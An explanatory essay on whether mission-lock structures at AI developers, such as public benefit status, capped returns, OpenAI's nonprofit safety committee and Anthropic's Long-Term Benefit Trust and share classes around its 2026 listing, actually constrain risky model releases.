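# Mission-Locked Governance in AI Companies: Moral Alibi or Genuine Constraint?

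## What does it mean to lock a mission into an AI company?

A mission lock is a legal or ownership arrangement that founders adopt to keep a company to a stated public purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have adopted such arrangements. Supporters see them as a check on companies that build a dangerous technology, but critics think they let companies look responsible while taking much the same risks as everyone else.

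The stock-market listing of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, made the disagreement concrete in November 2026. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On October 26, 2026, the company submitted Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that American regulators require before a company offers shares to the public. The filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and spent 93 of its 335 pages on risks of all kinds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such documents routinely contain long lists of risks, but few companies if any had told investors that their technology might cause human extinction, as Reuters'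 *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) noted of an earlier draft.

In the same document, Anthropic described a governance structure it had created to help hold the company to its mission. The offering was the largest in history and the first by a company at the frontier of AI. Anthropic and its founders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised about $93.5 billion, and a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). The offer price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.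 On the first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over the safety of new systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

### Shareholders, boards, charters and duties

A share usually carries a claim on the company's value and a vote on certain questions, but a company can separate the two, as Anthropic did. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that all of Anthropic's ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so the public cannot gain a majority however many it buys. The seven founders jointly hold one special share, which carries the other 50.1% and no claim on profits.

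A company's board of directors hires and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but it does not run the business day to day. Shareholders usually elect the directors, so controlling those elections is the main way to control the company.

A charter is the founding document that a company files with the state where it incorporates, which for Anthropic is Delaware. Founders use it to set out the classes of shares, the voting rights and, if they wish, a purpose. Companies can amend their charters. In a 2021 document quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic committed itself to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; the purpose now refers to humanity's "long-term benefit". The change looks harmless, but it shows that a purpose in a charter is only as secure as the rules for amending it.

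Fiduciary duty requires people who manage others' affairs to serve those others' interests rather than their own. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in an Associated Press story. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty, on Gadinis's account, because it far exceeded what their advisers thought the company was worth.

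### Four devices

A mission statement alone does not bind a company to its mission. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus in 2004, but the words had no legal force. Google DeepMind still professes a mission to benefit humanity while operating inside Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. The devices below supplement a mission statement with a rule or a person.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed more than the price when Elon Musk offered to buy it. PBC status changes what directors must consider but doesn't determine who chooses them, and how much the duty demands in practice depends on Delaware law. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs. The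 others on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

Capped returns limit how much investors may earn, with anything above the limit going to a nonprofit. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, someone who puts in $1 million can never take out more than $10 million. Once investors reach the cap, they gain nothing from further profit and have less reason to press for it. Until then, they have as much reason as any other investor, so a very high cap may never matter. Anthropic has promised a public benefit fund at least 5% of its stock, and its seven founders say they will give away four-fifths of their fortunes, according to Boston 25 News. Unlike a cap, neither promise limits what the remaining shareholders can make.

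Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints and can remove the directors of a for-profit company. A charity has no shareholders to enrich, and its own directors answer for a charitable purpose, so in principle they have no financial reason to favor a risky product. In practice, their independence depends largely on whether the same people sit on both boards and how much of the charity's wealth is held in shares of the company it supervises. OpenAI, the best-known case among AI companies, has gone from nonprofit to "capped-profit" hybrid to PBC. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) traces this sequence in a study of corporate structure at the leading laboratories.

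A benefit trust lets trustees with no financial stake choose some or all of a company's directors. Anthropic's version is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five trustees that holds a single special share. The trustees can elect and remove directors, but they cannot sell the share or profit from it, and they do not own the business in the way a controlling charity might. Anthropic counts those directors as a majority of its board, though the founders have a say over one of the seats, and how much the trustees could achieve against the founders' wishes is disputed.

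### What "alibi or constraint" runs together

People who ask whether such a structure is a moral alibi or a genuine constraint are usually asking several questions at once: whether it changes what the company does, whether it changes how much blame the company deserves, and whether it changes how outsiders treat the company.

A genuine constraint changes a company's conduct from what it would have been otherwise, even when that requires a sacrifice. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes if public benefit becomes expensive. Even then the evidence can mislead, because no one can observe the same company without the structure. If Amodei would keep his listing-day promise under any corporate form, the structure has no effect while he and people like him are in charge, and Anthropic's good behavior in those years is weak evidence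 that the structure works. It would begin to matter when they face a temptation they cannot resist, or when they leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes Anthropic's fairly detailed plans for their departure.

Blame is harder, because a wrong act and a blameworthy agent are different things. Suppose a pharmacist hands a patient the wrong pills because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle. This was wrong in the sense that anybody who knew what was in the bottle would have refused to do it, but few people would blame the pharmacist, who read the label and had no reason to doubt it. A pharmacist who tries to poison a customer but picks up a bottle of sugar tablets by mistake harms nobody, yet she deserves a great deal of blame. Philosophers and lawyers call the amount of blame an agent deserves culpability.

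A moral alibi is a fact about a company's structure that someone offers as a reason to blame the company less for what it does. Unlike an alibi in court, it does not deny the act. Someone can concede that the company exposed the public to danger and still ask for a lighter judgment because careful people with the right incentives made the decision. AI companies cannot plead ignorance of the danger, as the first pharmacist could. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported, and Anthropic has since described the danger at length to its investors. AI companies can still offer other excuses, such as having taken unusual care or having displaced a more reckless rival. How much these excuses should reduce blame depends on one's theory of blame.

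Outsiders include investors, employees, customers, courts and legislators, and a structure may influence some of them but not others. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* highlights a claim in the prospectus, where Anthropic's founders told investors that devotion to the mission helps the company attract talented staff. If they are right, the structure can benefit the company commercially, whatever its effect on safety. Legislators matter more. When CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* appeared in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, and a legislator who trusts a company's internal arrangements has less reason to pass one.

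An invented company, Fenwick Labs, shows how the answers can differ. Fenwick is a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects most of its directors. Shortly before a launch, its testers find that the new model will sometimes guide a user through growing a dangerous pathogen. A proper repair would take four months, and a competitor will launch in two. The chief executive wants to release the model with a partial filter, but the trust-elected directors outvote her. Fenwick delays the launch and loses its largest customer. Directors answerable to investors would have released the model, so the structure changed what the company did.

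Fenwick then releases the repaired model. The testers rate the new filter as good but imperfect, somebody gets around it, and people die. Fenwick may deserve less blame than an ordinary company would, since it gave up a lot to be cautious. But the trust had filled the board with experts, who understood the remaining danger better than any competitor's directors did, and they approved the release anyway. One can believe that the structure improved Fenwick's conduct without reducing its culpability, or even while increasing it.

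Suppose instead that Fenwick's chief executive is a cautious person who would have waited the four months under any board. The trust then has no effect on the launch. It may still count in her favor, because years earlier she gave up power over her own board when nobody was forcing her to. But the health ministry has read about the trust and excuses Fenwick from an inspection that it requires of other laboratories. The trust has greatly changed how outsiders treat Fenwick without changing what Fenwick does, and the public may be less safe than if Fenwick were an ordinary corporation that the ministry inspected.

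### The main positions

Those who regard the structure as a real check point out that ordinary investors cannot vote out Anthropic's leadership for forgoing revenue. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. This case is strong if the danger comes from impatient shareholders but weaker if it comes from the founders, since insulation from investors protects whoever holds power inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as letting the founders overrule the LTBT if employees side with them. He thinks the trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) makes a related complaint that it is unclear what would happen if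 the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to correct course.

Others see the structure as ethics-washing, the use of ethical language or institutions to gain trust or avoid regulation without a matching change in conduct. Lévesque makes the most systematic case. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal structures differ widely, and concludes that all of them resolve tensions between mission and money in favor of money. If companies with such different structures do behave alike, that is real evidence that structure matters little. It is not conclusive, because three companies in one market are a small sample and outsiders rarely learn when a board has declined to approve a launch. Critics can also point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down.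 Amodei has answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can verify some of his company's claims now and that others depend on the future. That answer is fair but limited, because it leaves the public waiting for evidence while the company keeps building.

One can also think a mission lock is useful but morally beside the point. Most of the people who bear the risk of a catastrophe own no shares, elect no directors and never agreed to the risk. A trust determines which insiders decide on their behalf, but it does not obtain their consent. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. That accusation is about what the companies built and what they knew, so describing the board does not answer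 it. One objection to this view is that people ordinarily care how a decision was made, and judge a hospital that consulted its ethics committee less harshly than one that ignored it. The reply is that the hospital deserves credit for consulting the committee only if the committee could have stopped the operation.

The remaining position is that a mission lock is necessary for responsible development but not sufficient. Restraint, which means forgoing, delaying or limiting the training or release of a system because of its risks, costs money. Investors with ordinary rights may not tolerate it for long, so a company that hopes to practice it needs some protection from them. But the protection covers only that company, and competitors can take the customers it turns away. Kreps raised the possibility that pressure from open Chinese models will lead American companies to reconsider their safeguards.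 Amodei holds something close to this position. He has said that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and in a September 2026 essay he asked the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

The claim that a mission lock is necessary and the claim that it is not sufficient need separate support. Competition gives good reason to doubt that any company's internal rules could be enough. The claim that a lock is necessary is easier to refute, because a single conventional corporation that held back a profitable model for safety reasons, and kept doing so under shareholder pressure, would disprove it.

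## What do public benefit status and capped returns require of a company?

Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. According to the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen now trade on public markets or plan to soon. Sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law set out the rules specific to PBCs, which otherwise follow the same law as any other Delaware corporation. The main addition is a duty to balance interests. Much of the rest concerns how directors can satisfy that duty and who may sue if they don't.

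### The duty to balance

Section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. It need not be measurable. An opinion piece, Portfolio's *Véget kell vetni az AI vállalatok szemfényvesztő megközelítésének* (2025), objected that AI companies' stated purposes are vague enough to justify almost any activity. The objection has some force, because directors could sincerely claim that releasing a powerful model benefits humanity by possibly speeding up medical research, or that withholding the same model does so by possibly preventing an attack.

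Section 365(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public benefit named in its charter with the interests of shareholders and of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but it assigns no weights or order of priority. Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a model that would earn $2 billion but might help someone build a weapon. The directors would breach their duty if they ignored the danger to strangers, but normally not if they studied it and released the model anyway.

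Under Section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Lawyers call this a safe harbor, and few serious boards would fail the last test. Directors must weigh the safety of people affected by the company's conduct, but under the same subsection, the company's public benefit status creates no duty to those people.

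Delaware lets a corporation shield its directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones. Under Section 365(c), a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests does not count as disloyal unless the charter says otherwise, and owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. A PBC can therefore shield such a director from paying damages for getting the balance wrong.

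The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, pointed out that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit picked the directors. Both statements are correct, because the law requires directors to consider the public benefit but lets them choose whether to favor it. OpenAI's earlier governing documents did require the company to put its charitable mission ahead of profit, and Dorff and Whitmer wanted the same priority in the charter of its new PBC. They were campaigning against the restructuring at the time, but their reading of the statute follows from its text.

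Founders who want more than a permission can write into the charter that failing to balance competing interests is a breach of loyalty, or that the company must seek certification from an outside body. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a PBC's optional clauses than from its status as a PBC.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a listed PBC, shares with a market value of at least $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

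Anthropic had about 13.20 billion shares outstanding after its offering, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). Two percent of that is 264 million shares, worth about $21.9 billion at the $83 offer price. The $2 million threshold is far lower, requiring only 24,097 shares at that price, or about 0.00018% of the company. Shareholders may combine their holdings, so a hundred people with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person, would qualify together. Listing therefore made the duty much easier to enforce, because until then only investors with billions of dollars in the company could have met the threshold at anything like this valuation.

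Someone with ten shares still cannot sue alone over the directors' duty to balance interests. For traditional corporations, Delaware sets no minimum holding for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, according to the casebook platform H2O. Small shareholders therefore face a barrier to enforcing the public benefit duty that they do not face when suing over ordinary mismanagement.

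People without shares cannot sue under section 367, including customers, employees who hold only options, and anyone who might die in a catastrophe. They keep any claims they have under other law, such as negligence. An advocacy group with $2 million to invest could buy enough stock to sue, though Delaware generally limits derivative suits to decisions made while the plaintiff owned the stock. Even the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not seem to qualify, since it owns only one share. It would have to rely on its power to replace directors.

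The statute also doesn't give any public official the job of enforcing the duty. For charities, by contrast, attorneys general can act on the public's behalf to protect the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* warned that OpenAI's proposed move to a PBC would undermine that power, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with two attorneys general was partly a response to such concerns.

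The shareholders who can sue often have little reason to challenge a risky release. They profit if it goes well, and much of the damage falls on other people if it goes badly. Suits over how the board balanced profit against public benefit are more likely to come from investors who think it gave up too much money than from those who think it took too much risk.

### Reports and exits

Section 366 requires a Delaware PBC to report on its public benefit at least once every two years, and only to its shareholders. Press accounts disagree about how often a PBC must report, and The Conversation describes an annual report to shareholders and the public. A charter can promise annual or public reports, but Delaware law does not require them. Whether the report must be public matters less for a company with thousands of shareholders, which could hardly keep it private.

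The statement must contain the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Since the board chooses the objectives and the standards, a developer could measure its benefit to humanity by how many people use its free service and report excellent results. The disclosures securities law requires of every listed company may be more informative. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the incentive for transparency could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

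Giving up public benefit status has become easier. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained a section headed "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights," but Delaware removed those special requirements in 2020. The ordinary rule for amending a charter now applies, so the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the vote would let them block an exit alone. They could also approve one if the board proposed it and the charter gave nobody else a veto, so the company's public benefit status depends on their continued commitment to it while they control those votes.

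xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left the form so quietly that commentators kept describing it as a member. It had incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, in order to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. It had given up the status by May 2024, but the change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025. In the meantime, Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism* discussed the risks that xAI's benefit status posed to its investors, and Fortune (2025) still listed the company among the industry's PBCs. In May 2026, Musk said xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and continue as SpaceXAI, as РБК's *Маск объявил о ликвидации xAI после соглашения с Anthropic* reported.

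Nevada requires benefit corporations to publish a report every year, a stricter rule than Delaware's. Yet people who wrote about xAI's structure for a living failed to notice for more than a year that the company was no longer a benefit corporation, so the status probably had not exposed it to much scrutiny.

### The case for the form

The argument for the PBC is that it gives directors freedom they would lack in an ordinary corporation. Under a Delaware doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must, under certain conditions, get the best price for shareholders. A PBC's directors could refuse the highest bidder because they expected it to abandon the company's safety precautions. Law professors interviewed for Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* were fairly confident of this, but no court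 ruled on it until the Delaware Court of Chancery did so on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower urgently needed $17 million in cash under the terms of its debt, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs*. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in financing if they could convert about $109 million of debt into stock at $2.25 a share, which would give them nearly 85% of the company. MPower was last valued in 2021, at $15.50 a share. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and minority shareholders sued because they thought the directors should have found a better price.

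The court held that PBC directors have no duty to maximize the sale price, since that would conflict with their duty to balance competing interests. It dismissed the suit under the safe harbor because the shareholders had not alleged facts suggesting that the committee was uninformed, conflicted or irrational. National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value* concluded that a PBC board may reject the highest bid if accepting it would undermine the company's mission.

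Directors have substantial freedom, but the safe harbor does not depend on whether they use it for the mission. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* noted that the MPower deal handed control to two hedge funds. The plaintiffs complained only about money, so the court did not need to decide whether the deal served students. The court also left open whether judges should examine the reasonableness of a PBC board's balancing more closely when control changes hands, so a later case may narrow directors' freedom.

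The defense is weaker for product releases than for a sale of the company. Courts rarely second-guess a conventional company's business decisions, and its board could justify delaying a dangerous model as a way to avoid lawsuits and protect its reputation. PBC status helps only if directors want to be cautious, and it makes the most difference when they believe that caution will cost shareholders money even in the long run and want to say so openly. That could well happen in AI, where the company would bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

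### What OpenAI's cap did

A cap on returns changes investors' incentives rather than directors' duties. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in and assigned anything above that to the nonprofit. Engadget reports that the company expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion under a 100-times cap, according to The Conversation. A stake of that size could pay out as follows.

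| Payout without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |
| $250 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |

The cap can affect decisions before anyone reaches it, but only if some possible payout lies above it. Suppose an investor cares only about the average payout. A cautious plan would certainly pay $50 billion, while a reckless plan has a 20% chance of paying $400 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $80 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With a $100 billion cap, it is worth only $20 billion, so the investor prefers the cautious plan. If the reckless plan instead had a 90% chance of paying $90 billion, it would be worth $81 billion with or without the cap, and the investor would prefer it either way.

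OpenAI also reportedly changed the rules in 2023 so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. A 100-times cap growing at that rate would double in less than four years and exceed 600 times after ten.

Even a low cap on returns would affect only who receives the gains. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its profits go to Microsoft or to a charity. A cap also doesn't change the fact that investors cannot lose more than they put in, however much harm the company causes. The cap is better understood as a response to the fear that advanced AI will concentrate wealth than as a safety measure.

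OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 because it wanted more capital. In late 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it adopted a structure without profit caps. It argued that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." Michael Dorff, a corporate law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that a limit of 100 times seemed unlikely to hinder fundraising. That is plausible for the first investors, but later ones could expect lower multiples and may have disliked the complexity as much as the limit. According to Lévesque, the cost of training and running AI systems generally pushes companies toward investors' terms, whatever structure they started with.

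The October 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's nonprofit about 26% of the company's stock in place of its claim to returns above investors' caps. Suppose those caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $260 billion under the new arrangement and nothing under the old one. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion, so the exchange favors the nonprofit if OpenAI is a great commercial success but leaves it much worse off if OpenAI creates wealth far beyond the caps. Either way, the charity that supervises OpenAI has a financial interest in its growth.

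## Who can stop OpenAI or Anthropic from taking a risk?

Delaware law leaves directors largely free to choose between caution and profit, so the power to stop a dangerous release depends on who picks the directors and who can overrule them. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release, but most of the people who supervised the company when it adopted this arrangement also sat on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, but they cannot halt a release. They can only elect and remove directors, and they share part of that power with the founders.

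### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its restructuring in October 2025 because both had authority over its nonprofit. Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, meaning she would not try to block the plan as long as OpenAI kept certain commitments. Bonta's office had investigated for about a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He said he had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritize safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose.

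Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them. Investors and employees own most of the stock but choose none of the directors.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require extra safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It does not need to persuade the chief executive or replace a director first. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power.

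The terms also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, whereas a PBC's directors ordinarily balance profit against other interests. If an early release would earn OpenAI an extra $3 billion, its directors could not count the money as a reason to accept more danger.

This rule is stricter than anything in the Delaware statute, but a determined director could get around it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that the mission favors release, because revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. The rule's effect also depends on who decides whether a question concerns safety. Overruling the testers is plainly a safety decision,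 but giving them two weeks instead of six could be treated as ordinary scheduling.

The independence requirements are modest. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may not join the company's board, though he can observe its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Foundation also had one year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring, all the other Foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board.

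The Foundation's directors were therefore mostly supervising themselves. Directors who sit on both boards know the business and depend less on executives to brief them, but they are unlikely to condemn a launch plan they have just approved on the other board. Two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can put an objection on the record, but they would lose any vote in which all the other directors opposed them.

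The attorneys general provide some outside enforcement. They can investigate whether the Foundation is serving its charitable purpose and ask a court to make it do so. The attorneys general could show a clear breach if the Foundation's board abolished the committee or ignored its decisions. Their case would be much harder if the committee studied a dangerous model and sincerely approved it. Neither attorney general approves individual models, and a judge could act quickly only if somebody told the attorney general about the danger before the release.

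### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic distributes power through its shares. Anthropic described five classes on the front page of its prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
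| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* asked whether Anthropic could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion the company had raised over the previous year. Class N shares partly address this concern, because strategic partners who hold them cannot vote against a cautious board. These partners can still apply pressure through contracts, since Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count.

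The founders hold their special share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each of the seven has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of them can therefore decide how to cast the 50.1%. Dario Amodei cannot do so alone, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share is generally voted the same way as the Class A shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Some decisions require more than a simple majority.

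Issuing new stock does not dilute the founders' special share, because its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%. The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, as Financial Express reported. If all seven vote together, they control about 61%.

That vote does not extend to the directors the Trust elects. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, described the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a group of experts who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. A majority is four of the board's seven seats.

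The Trust can freely fill only three of the seven board seats. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders can decide who gets them because they hold 50.1% of the vote. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but Boston 25 News reports that nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The Trust and the founders can therefore count on three votes each, and the seventh director, who breaks ties, needs to be acceptable to both.

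Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is a founder of the company and sits on the nominating committee, which limits the Trust's power. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but an exemption for a "controlled company" helped her join. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust has so much power over its board.

A shared seat could help in a crisis, because a seventh director whom both the founders and the trustees respect might be harder to dismiss as a partisan. But someone who needs the founders' approval to get the job is unlikely to have a record of opposing them.

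The Trust did not always use its power. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom it had put on the board, resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that it had not replaced him by October 7. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but for about five months the board had only three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The rules let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. This is some of the most concrete evidence about how the Trust operates, and it is not encouraging. The trustees may have had a good reason for the delay, such as difficulty finding someone qualified who had no ties to a competitor, but a body that exists mainly to choose directors should be able to choose one in less than five months.

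The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose, who would vote on a release, can have one. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, held 9,410 shares in stock awards before the listing. A charitable fund that he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express, and another director, Chris Liddell, was considering a $3 million purchase. Hastings could not keep the fund's gains, and these sums are small compared with the founders' holdings.

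### Can the founders overrule the Trust?

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the Trust with employees' support, the Trust protects the public from investors but not from the founders and employees when they act together. They are a likely source of danger when everyone at the company holds stock and believes in the product.

The filing's front page says that employee shares vote on "certain limited matters" but does not list them, so it neither confirms Mowshowitz's reading nor rules it out. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an earlier report that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues. The founders already have a majority on general matters, so they would need employees' votes only for a decision that requires a separate vote or a larger majority. Rewriting the Trust's powers could well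 be such a decision. His reading is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require the exact clause.

Overruling the trustees could mean reversing a single decision or, much more seriously, abolishing their right to elect directors. By loops's reading, Anthropic's charter before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. They could convert the Trust's shares into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and a large majority of several share classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust from outside must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs it.

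Anthropic had not published that agreement as of October 7, 2026, though loops thought it might do so as part of the listing. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, apparently bound the Trust too and may have restricted whom it could appoint. Outsiders could then see that the trustees elected directors, but not who could take this right away. This gap is serious because the agreement could undo most of what the charter grants. Publishing it would do Anthropic little harm unless it contained something embarrassing.

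The trustees' own positions are also not very secure. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to a company statement that loops quotes. Investors therefore can't choose them, but a majority of trustees can drop a troublesome colleague within a year.

### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' special vote can remain in force after most of the founders are no longer eligible. According to Libnanews, Anthropic starts winding it down only after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. The company takes back the special share 450 days later, without paying for it, so the whole process takes about a year and a half. The one or two founders who remain may be able to direct the vote in the meantime, though other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end it sooner.

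Once the special share is gone, Class A stockholders elect the directors whom the Trust does not. The founders would still have about 22% of that vote if they kept all their ordinary shares, but they have promised to give away most of their wealth. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. A buyer of Anthropic's stock would have to win elections in more than one year to replace all the shareholder-elected directors.

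If the founders left the nominating committee, the Trust would keep its right to elect directors and would probably have more influence over the seventh seat. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run the company at that stage. The structure may therefore be weakest as a check while the founders are in charge, and strongest years later. That order makes sense if the founders are trustworthy and their successors might not be. It is much less reassuring if the greatest danger will come in the next few years, or if the founders are the people who need watching.

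Someone who does not share the mission could also end up holding the Trust's share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion, so they would be weak protection if that person chose a majority of the board.

### A release worth billions

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have each finished a new model. Safety staff at each company find that the model can guide an untrained person through much of the work of making a pathogen, and they ask for three months to fix it. Each chief executive thinks the danger is exaggerated and wants to launch on Monday. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so losing a third of one quarter's revenue to a delay would cost it $5.6 billion.

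The times in this table are rough estimates rather than legal deadlines.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of the objection? | The committee's chair, if it reaches the company's board | Nobody outside management, as far as the published rules show |
| Who can say no? | The chief executive, the company's board or the safety committee | The chief executive or a majority of the board |
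| Who can remove those who say no? | The Foundation's board | The Trust for three directors, the Trust and the nominating committee for one, and the founders for three |
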